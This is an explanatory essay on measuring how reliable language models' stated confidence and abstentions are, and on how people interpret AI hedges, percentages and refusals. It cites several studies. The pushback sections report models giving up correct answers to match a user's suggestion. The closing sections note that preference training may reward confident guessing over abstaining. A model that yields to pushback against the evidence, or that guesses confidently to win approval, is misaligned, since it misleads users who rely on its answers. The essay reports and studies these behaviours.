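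A short test also rejects many good sources. A source that gets 2% of its answers wrong has about a 70% chance of making at least one error in 59 answers and so failing the test. If the librarian instead grades 181 answers and allows up to four errors, she can make the same claim about the error rate, and this source has about a 70% chance of passing.

She has to decide how many answers to grade before she starts. Suppose she finds one error in 59 answers, grades 34 more to reach 93, and accepts the source if all 34 are right. A source with a 5% error rate would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 4.8%, because she has given it a second chance.

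Very strict confidence thresholds often leave too few answers to judge how reliable they are. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, the model's recalibrated confidence reached 85% on only 2 of the 2,000 trivia questions. Both answers were right, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to 78%.

### When the questions change

These calculations assume that future questions come from the same pool as the tested ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied what happens when that assumption fails. They trained an early question-answering program to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a mixture of similar questions and questions from five other collections. When the program gave its answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on questions like those in its training and 45% of the time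 on the others.

If 80% of the released answers had to be right, the program could answer 48% of the mixed questions. A separate checker, trained on the program's right and wrong answers, raised this to 54% when it had seen only familiar questions, and to 56% when it had also seen some from one of the other collections. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have raised it to 75%.

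The checker helped little when all the questions were familiar or all were unfamiliar. The problem was mainly in applying one threshold to both kinds, because the program did not lower its confidence enough on the unfamiliar ones. A user whose questions vary widely should therefore make her sample equally varied.

A newer model, Qwen3-14B, had a similar problem. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, researchers calibrated a trained checker for the model on trivia and applied it unchanged to questions that people had typed into Google. At the 85% threshold, no more than about 15% of the released answers should be wrong. The error rate was 11.3% on trivia but 33.8% on the Google questions, even though the checker released answers to only 4.3% of the Google questions, compared with 20.9% of the trivia questions. Strict automatic grading probably exaggerated the error rates, since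 it marked 40 right answers wrong, 19 of them on Google questions. Even after correcting the grades they had reviewed, the researchers could not show that using the checker on the Google questions was better than always abstaining.

The checker still ranked the answers to the Google questions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, so a threshold chosen on those questions might have worked better. A user who moves to a new subject should choose and test a new threshold even if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones.

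### Groups that the average hides

A threshold can pass the test and still be unsafe for some questions. Suppose 90% of a model's confident answers are on general subjects and are wrong 1% of the time, while the other 10% are about drug interactions and are wrong 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 3.9%, so the claim that it is below 5% is true but would badly mislead someone asking about drug interactions. To make the same claim about that subject, she needs to check 59 confident answers on it and find no errors.

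Raising the confidence threshold can widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested programs that sort images or short texts into categories. One program classified how two sentences were logically related. When it answered only the half of cases in which its confidence was highest, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group, but from 77% to 95% on the second-worst. On another task, classifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the threshold rose.

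The programs had learned shortcuts that work for most cases. For example, a program that detects fluid around the lungs in X-rays may rely on the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. It can then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still be waiting for treatment. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't remove such errors if the program gives these wrong answers high confidence.

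Jones and colleagues also compared each program with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random across groups. The real programs did worse on the worst-performing group. Training that made the groups' accuracies similar before abstention largely solved the problem, but it required knowing which group each training example belonged to. These programs were much simpler than chatbots, so the results show that the problem can happen, but not how often it happens in current models.

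Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy within each group in a chosen set, and the groups may overlap. A tester can measure the shortfall by calculating the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy for each group, which is the calibration term of the Brier score.

A developer can reduce this term step by step. She finds the group and confidence level where the error adds most to the Brier score, replaces that confidence with the observed accuracy, and repeats until the error is small in every group.

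*Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out that ordinary recalibration can't account for a model being more confident in some subjects than in others. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied multicalibration to language models, using topics as the groups, in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024).

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, using the probability the model gave to its own answer being true. For the worst topic in each question set, the table shows the square root of their calibration term, which is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

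| Question set | Before calibration | After ordinary calibration | After calibration by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62 | 25 | 18 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 73 | 36 | 26 |
| TriviaQA | 57 | 29 | 21 |
| PopQA (including obscure facts) | 86 | 66 | 30 |

After ordinary calibration, the gap in PopQA's worst topic was 66 points, much larger than the dataset's average gap. Calibrating by topic helped in every dataset but still left gaps of 18 to 30 points in the worst topic. Some of each gap is probably due to chance, since the worst topic may contain few answers.

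Even within a topic, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others. After calibration by topic, Fedorova and colleagues looked at computer-security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80%. The average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the model seemed well calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The published figures imply groups of 34 and 53 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

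Fedorova and colleagues had another model answer ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Grouping answers by these traits as well as by topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. A user who can see a model's reasoning might try a simple version by separately grading the answers where the reasoning goes back and forth between alternatives. The method still needs graded answers to questions that are representative of future ones, and it helps only with the groups that someone thought to include.

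### When the model changes

A model update can change how often answers marked "90%" are correct, even if the product keeps its name. Suppose a model's overall accuracy is 60%, and 96% of the answers it marks "certain" are correct. An update raises overall accuracy to 70%, but the new version marks every answer "certain", so only 70% of its "certain" answers are correct.

An improvement in calibration can also mislead users. Someone who has learned that the old model's "90%" answers are right 75% of the time will doubt the new model too much if its "90%" answers are right 90% of the time.

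Comparisons between models give indirect evidence of how large such changes could be. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small open models to state their confidence. On trivia, the calibration error was 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 26 for Gemma 2 9B and 44 for Qwen2.5 7B. On Natural Questions, Qwen had the smallest error, 34 points, compared with 42 for Llama and 48 for Gemma. A correction that suits one model on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another model or another kind of question. Different companies made these models, so successive versions of one product may differ less.

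After an update, a user can repeat her test by putting the old questions to the new version and grading only the answers that have changed. Before grading, she can check what share of the answers now exceed her confidence threshold. If it has jumped from 30% to 60%, a given confidence figure probably no longer indicates the same accuracy, unless the model has also become much more accurate. Even if the share is unchanged, the answers above the threshold may be less reliable than before.

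### Long answers

A model that is reliable on short answers can still be unreliable on long ones. If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For a 95% chance that the whole biography is right, each claim must have about a 99.7% chance of being right. A tester grading single claims would need almost 1,200 in a row without an error to establish this.

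Claims in a real answer are rarely independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography may be wrong at once. When claims are 95% reliable, 95% of biographies could be entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, or every biography could contain one error in 20 claims. A user can't tell from that figure alone how many biographies are free of errors.

The tester should grade whatever the reader will rely on. Someone who wants only a date of death from a biography needs to know how often such dates are right, while someone who plans to reprint the biography needs a test that counts the whole text as wrong if it contains any error that matters. That second test needs 59 whole biographies, because 59 claims from three biographies would be weak evidence about the others. A single "90% confident" at the end of a long answer is ambiguous, since it could refer to the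 typical claim or to the whole answer.

### When the user pushes back

The librarian's test used the model's first reply in a new conversation. Users often ask whether the model is sure or tell it that it is wrong, and its confidence may be less reliable after that.

Zhang and colleagues measured calibration error separately for each turn of a conversation. After the models gave their first answers, the researchers tried to talk them out of those answers. On trivia, the error in stated confidence rose from 22 to 42 points for Llama, from 44 to 58 for Qwen and from 26 to 31 for Gemma. Confidence could also rise when a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which happened in about 24% of the conversations in which Llama's confidence, measured from its token probabilities, increased.

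The models' internal activations still held useful information. A small network that Zhang and colleagues trained on Llama's activations had an error of only 2.3 points on trivia after the pushback. But a user with only a chat window can't use this method.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models' reactions to advice with the ideal response. The models chose between two latitudes for a city and then received advice, supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy. The researchers could also hide a model's first answer from it, which they could not do with a person.

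Suppose a model is 80% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When Gemma 3 12B was not shown its first answer, it reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as the rule requires, on average. In this example, a reaction that strong would lower its confidence to about 37%, so it would change its answer. It reacted to supporting advice only about 1.1 times as strongly as the rule requires.

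When its initial confidence was below 77%, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time, even in response to an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50%. With two options, such an adviser is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect.

The opposite happened when Gemma was shown its own first answer. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases, compared with 32.5% when the first answer was hidden, and showing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 points. GPT-4o showed similar biases. The older reasoning model o1-preview also tended to keep its first answer when shown it, but the researchers could not measure its confidence. The advice in this experiment was attributed to a model rather than a user, and challenges from people may have different effects.

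*Not One Belief* compares several ways a user might push back. Telling small open models that they were wrong, without suggesting another answer, made them abandon some right answers but corrected few wrong ones. Of 81 trivia errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, asking several more times corrected two, and starting a new chat corrected none. The model mostly adopted whatever answer the user supplied. Giving it the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording, but when the user suggested a plausible wrong answer, the model often gave up a right one.

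When the researcher let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of the questions where it had made these persistent errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had consistently answered correctly.

Repeating a question can still expose errors. The 81 errors in these results had already survived one repetition, so they exclude those that repetition exposes most easily, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. But a user should not treat a repeated answer, or the model's agreement with her own suggestion, as confirmation.

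A retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of Qwen2.5-7B's persistent errors when it contained the answer, but at most about one in six when it didn't. Across four models, sentences without the answer also caused the models to abandon up to 70% of their right answers. By the time a user has found a passage that contains the answer, she has already done most of the checking herself.

### What users can take from published tests

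Most people will not grade 200 answers, so they depend on published tests. The Artificial Analysis test is one of the more useful because it lets models abstain and reports results by subject. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it in 2025, models from three companies led in its six broad subject areas. Those rankings are out of date, but they suggest that someone who wants a model for legal questions should look at the results for law rather than the overall score.

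The test differs from ordinary use. It instructs the model to answer only if it is confident, so a user who wants similar behaviour should include such an instruction in her prompt. The model must give short, exact answers without web search, so the results don't apply directly to long answers or to a chatbot that can look things up. Jackson and colleagues chose difficult questions, so a model may be more reliable on everyday ones. The model doesn't state its confidence as a percentage, so the test can't measure how often its "90%" answers are right.

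The results for a single topic are also imprecise. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, an average of about 143 per topic. A model that answered half of them gave about 71 answers per topic. Even if all 71 were right, the true error rate could be as high as 4%. Artificial Analysis's methodology page lists only 3,000 questions for the revised version, which raises that limit to about 8%. Such results can help a user choose between models with very different error rates, but they can't establish that a model's answers on one topic are almost always right.

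A user could rely on a model's stated confidence without testing it herself only if the developer published, for each subject, how many answers the model gives at each confidence level and how many of them are right. The test questions should be a random sample of what people ask the product, and the model should have the same instructions and tools as in ordinary use. The developer should report separate results for long answers and for replies after a user pushes back. Someone outside the company should grade the answers, because the developer benefits from a good result.

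Developers are well placed to run this check because they can see what their users ask, although they would have to protect users' privacy. To claim an error rate below 5% in each of 42 subjects, a developer would need at least 59 confident answers per subject, or 2,478 in total, without an error. At 30% coverage, that takes about 8,300 questions for each version of the model. The developer would need more questions if some of the answers are wrong, or to be 95% sure of all 42 claims at once.

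## Do people interpret AI confidence and hedges correctly?

People usually believe an AI's answer less when it sounds unsure, as they should. But they disagree widely about how much doubt a phrase expresses, and they can't easily tell whether a model's confidence is worth following. As a result, even a good confidence signal can be much less useful to readers than it could be.

### Three ways to misuse a confidence signal

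A reader can believe answers that are confident but false, reject answers that are hedged but true, or ignore the model's stated confidence altogether. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It calls 50 of its answers "certain", and 45 of those are right. It introduces the other 50 with "probably", and 35 of those are right. The last two columns show the reader's score if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, or four times as many.

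| What the reader believes | Right | Wrong | Points at cost 1 | Points at cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the "certain" answers | 45 | 5 | 40 | 25 |

Discarding the hedged answers is a mistake when errors do little harm, because the reader loses 35 true answers to avoid 15 false ones. If errors would do serious harm, it is a mistake to ignore the hedges and believe every answer.

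Careful reading can't protect her from the 5 confident falsehoods, because their wording doesn't distinguish them from the confident answers that are true. She misreads the "certain" answers only if she trusts them more than their 90% accuracy warrants. An experiment that counts how often people believe confident wrong answers may therefore be measuring flaws in the AI's confidence signal rather than mistakes in how people interpret it.

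### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

Most answers come without a statement of confidence, so readers have to judge them by their content and tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States do this. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they computed from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

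With the models' ordinary explanations, the AUROC values were:

| Model | Questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models had useful information about which answers were right, but their explanations did not convey it.

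The participants' own knowledge helped them little. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that the researchers had varied in tone and length. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, contained only the answer and the statement of confidence.

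Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, for every model and both kinds of question. Longer explanations also raised it, but did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with nine-word ones. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the tone regardless of the model's actual confidence.

They then simulated matching the tone to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the trials in which the two happened to match, such as an "I am not sure" explanation for an answer with low internal confidence. In those trials, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations.

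This is good evidence that readers can use a hedge when it is informative. It is weaker evidence about how they would behave with a model that always hedged appropriately, because nobody in the experiment used one. Users of such a model might come to rely on its hedges more, or stop noticing them.

### How much the wording changes reliance

Small changes in wording can have very large effects when readers have nothing else to judge an answer by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer after different opening phrases.

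| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The order is sensible, but "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" are 16 points apart, though few speakers would say the two phrases differ in meaning. All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of that difference could be chance.

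The effect of a hedge also seems to depend on whose doubt it expresses. Kim and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with an AI's help. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered participants' confidence in the system and made them agree with it less often. Their answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. A plausible explanation is that readers take "it's not clear" to mean that the subject may be unclear to everyone, rather than as a warning about this answer.

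The reader's language also matters. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. For each question, they read only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up.

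Participants relied on confidently worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more by convention, so a reader may take a Japanese "I think" as politeness rather than doubt.

Rathi and colleagues interpret these results as overreliance. They estimate the risk by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by how often a model's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives a 7% chance in English and a 12% chance in Japanese that a reader will rely on a false, strongly worded answer.

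The calculation shows a risk, but "overreliance" is a questionable name for it. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in English were right 89% of the time, so readers who relied on only two thirds of them may have been too cautious. Strongly worded answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, were right 62% of the time, so the same level of reliance could be too high. Participants saw only the opening words of a reply, so they could not have adjusted their reliance to either model's accuracy.

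The Japanese speakers may also have had good reason to discount hedges so readily. Most of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in Japanese were weak, and its hedged answers were only slightly less accurate than its strongly worded ones, so a reader who treats such a hedge as a formality loses little information.

People tend to rely even more on plain statements than on strongly worded ones, according to earlier work cited by Rathi and colleagues. "The capital is South Tarawa" sounds more trustworthy than "I'm certain the capital is South Tarawa", perhaps because mentioning certainty raises the possibility of doubt. This is a problem for users because most wrong answers from current models carry no hedge.

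### Why people read the same hedge differently

Psychologists studied phrases such as "likely" and "possible" long before chatbots existed. Reviewing that work, Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A reader who takes "possibly Lisbon" to mean 17% will reject the answer whenever they require more confidence than that, while a reader who takes it to mean 89% will accept it even when a wrong answer does eight times as much harm as a right answer does good.

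Some of the disagreement over what a phrase means arises because people read it as a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one. With a well-calibrated source, this would count the event's frequency twice, because the source has already taken it into account. With current models, adjusting for context may help, since the same hedge tends to reflect lower internal confidence on question sets that a model finds harder.

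People also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. In one experiment that Ulmer and colleagues cite, participants inferred a higher probability when a doctor called deafness "possible" than when the doctor said the same of insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Listeners expect speakers to soften bad news, so they adjust the probability upward. A patient who makes the same adjustment with a chatbot may become more worried than the answer warrants, because the chatbot may not have been softening anything.

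It is hard to say how much of the variation is real disagreement about meaning. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had five people rate the confidence of each of 10,000 hedged statements, written by GPT-5 and three other models, from 0 to 100. Some raters gave 100 to statements that refused to answer, although the instructions said to give 0. The researchers therefore used the ratings of people who had followed that instruction to set an acceptable range for each level of confidence, which ran from one standard deviation below the average to one above.

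Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, about a quarter, fell inside the range. Assuming a bell-shaped spread, about two thirds should have fallen inside it if everyone had rated the statements as the careful group did. Many of the other raters may have been inattentive, but some may have read the phrases differently, and the filter removed both groups.

After the filtering, a small program could predict the average rating of a statement to within about 7 points. A developer could use such a program to choose a hedge that means 70% to the average reader. It would not help a reader who takes "probably" to mean 50% or 90%.

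### Does a percentage help?

Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words, while listeners tend to prefer numbers. A number such as 70% makes clear how confident the speaker is, but it doesn't specify what it is a percentage of.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users and showed them chatbot answers with confidence labels or percentages. Most preferred percentages. Some took a percentage to be the chance the answer was right, but others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from a cited source. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

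These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of being right expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong, while someone who takes it to mean that the AI has double-checked the answer expects almost none to be wrong.

The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, collecting the data in June 2025. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage, sources with matching wording, sources alone, or no indicator. The percentage version showed high confidence as 85% and low confidence as 30%.

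Participants rated the accuracy of the answer from 1 to 5. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so ratings differed by only about 0.15 points whether answers were grouped by marked confidence or by correctness. Answers marked as low confidence still averaged well above the midpoint of 3, which suggests that many participants largely ignored the marking.

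The researchers found no significant difference between formats, including percentages, in how strongly high and low confidence affected perceived accuracy. People trusted the chatbot slightly less when it gave a percentage than when it gave a label, but neither format produced significantly different trust from having no indicator.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the large contrast with the 4% and 96% that Zhou and colleagues found. In the similar experiment by Rathi and colleagues, participants had only the opening phrase to judge by. Warren and colleagues showed each person just one full, fluent answer with a label underneath, so nobody could compare a high label with a low one. Some of their hedged wording was also impersonal, such as a remark that few sources gave the same instructions. Chatbot users also see full answers, but they see many of them.

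The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that a bare percentage will correct readers' beliefs. A statement such as "about 85 in 100 answers like this one have turned out right" might do better, because readers would know what the number refers to.

### What readers make of a refusal

To benefit fully from a model that declines to answer when it is unsure, readers should notice that the answers it does give are more reliable and trust them more.

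*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make this inference. Each of the 599 participants saw 18 questions with replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI answered every question for one group and refused two or four of them for the others, with or without a short explanation. The researchers had prompted the models to write both true and false answers, and chose which version each participant saw.

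In one experiment, participants did not rate the refusing systems' answers as more accurate or more confident than those of the system that always answered. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. However, the refusals in this experiment did not reflect discernment, because the researchers spread them evenly over the questions. Half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so participants were right not to rate the refusing systems' answers as more accurate.

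The result shows that a developer can't count on refusals alone to raise trust. It leaves open whether people would notice if a system's refusals did make its answers more reliable. They would probably need to see evidence of its accuracy.

Telling users in advance when an AI will abstain may change how some of them respond. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. One group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it then withheld advice on two of the middle tasks. The other group received advice every time. On the last two tasks, both groups received the same kind of advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

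Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance was 53% with the selective adviser and 38% with the constant one. Among the rest, it was 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of selective advice differed significantly between the two groups. The self-rated experts also found the selective adviser less tiring, which may explain their higher acceptance of its advice better than a belief that the advice was more accurate.

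The constant adviser recommended a particular good option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one, while the selective adviser stayed silent in those cases. Experts may have resented this needless correction, so the gap between the two advisers may partly reflect irritation with the constant one.

A refusal also leaves the user free to admit that she doesn't know either. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to say so, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In one of its experiments, 310 people answered six questions, some with the option to consult a model, and could decline any of them. Merely having an answer available may therefore make readers less willing to withhold belief.

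### Trust after a confident mistake

People's trust changes as they learn how often a source is right. In two experiments on witness testimony, Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that confident witnesses seemed more credible at first, but an error damaged a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about it. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a confident one. The researchers concluded that people judge a witness's calibration as well as her confidence. A witness who was unsure about the detail she got wrong has shown that she knows the limits of her memory, so her confident statements remain credible.

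If people judged AI models in the same way, they would gradually stop believing models that were confidently wrong. Warren and colleagues found some support for this. After participants rated the chatbot, the researchers told them whether its answer was right and asked again how much they trusted it. On the five-point scale, trust fell by 1.42 points on average after a wrong answer and rose by 0.45 after a right one. It fell more when the wrong answer was confident.

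This finding is weaker than the one about witnesses. Confident answers started with somewhat better ratings, so a larger drop could leave both kinds of wrong answer at the same final level of trust. The published comparison doesn't show that people ended up trusting the hesitant chatbot more.

Repeated interaction is a better test. Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game in which they saw an AI's answers and confidence, then learned the result of each bet. Even a few answers with misleading confidence reduced their trust and winnings, and trust recovered very slowly. The kind of harm depended on whether the AI had been confident and wrong or unconfident and right.

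Slow recovery of trust is sensible if the errors revealed a lasting fault, but it leads users to reject correct answers if the errors came from an unusual batch of questions. Suppose a model's "certain" answers are right 96% of the time, and a new user happens to see two of the wrong ones in her first week. If she then stops believing answers marked "certain", she will reject 24 correct answers for every wrong one she avoids.

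### Can users learn what a model's confidence is worth?

A user who knows how often a model is right at each confidence level can make good use of its confidence figures even if they are badly calibrated. She might learn this if she found out often enough which answers were right. The betting game shows that people respond to such feedback, but it is easier to lose trust in a source after errors than to learn how accurate it is at each confidence level.

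How much feedback a user needs depends on what she wants to know. The chance that ten "certain" answers in a row are all right is 66% if the true accuracy rate is 96%, but less than 1% if it is 60%. So she can tell a good signal from a useless one fairly quickly. To claim an error rate below 5%, she would need 59 "certain" answers without a mistake.

These results accumulate slowly in ordinary use. Suppose she asks five factual questions a day, the model calls half of its answers certain, and she later learns the correct answer to one question in ten. She gets feedback on a "certain" answer about once every four days. It takes 40 days to collect ten results and almost eight months to collect 59, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

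Professionals can wait even longer for feedback. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. The researchers gave their participants no feedback to reproduce these conditions.

The feedback users get is also a biased sample. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most checked some answers, but only 14 said they always did. One interviewee said he would use a confidence indicator to decide how much research to do himself. This is a sensible way to save effort, but someone who checks only the hedged answers learns how often those are right and almost nothing about the confident ones, which she believes without checking.

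She also notices some errors more easily than others. In the survey, 81% of people recalled at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous month. They would have caught these because the answer contradicted something they already knew or failed when they acted on it. She would usually miss a wrong date in an obscure biography, and if she counted that answer at all, she would count it as a success.

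A user can reduce both biases by occasionally checking a random sample of confident answers, including those that seem obviously right. Few people are likely to do this, but a product could do some of the checking for them by showing how often its answers at each confidence level have been correct.

### Can better wording overcome the appeal of a sure answer?

The experiments give reasonable grounds for improving how models express doubt, even if readers learn nothing about probability. Readers trust hedged answers less, and first-person hedges made participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment more accurate. Matching a model's tone to its internal confidence also narrowed the gap between what the model can answer correctly and what readers believe it can.

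However, stronger warnings involve a trade-off, as imperfect signals usually do. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced reliance on wrong answers but also led people to reject more right ones.

A more serious objection is that people may not want a model that admits doubt. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. True answers satisfied them most and refusals least. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they had rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2. A brief explanation raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent.

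People with a strong need for definite answers may be the hardest to help. They gave better overall ratings to the system that never refused, and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. A developer who gave them the assurance they prefer would expose them to errors they are less likely to notice.

Nahar and colleagues warn that preference training on ratings like these could reward models more for guessing than for abstaining. This would add to the incentive to guess created by tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

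The objection is much stronger against refusals than against hedges. A hedged answer still gives the reader something to use, and the human judges in Liu and colleagues' tests mostly preferred faithfully hedged replies. Xu and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a model more when it expressed medium uncertainty than when it expressed high or low uncertainty. Even refusals did less damage than the satisfaction scores suggest, because the average participant in Nahar and colleagues' study gave the refusing systems about the same overall rating as the one that always answered.

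The people who preferred a false answer to a refusal also hadn't been told which answers were false. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, correctness made a very large difference to trust, and the type of confidence indicator no longer made a significant one. If developers told people which answers were wrong before collecting their ratings, those people would probably rate confident guesses much less favorably, and developers could train the model on those ratings instead.
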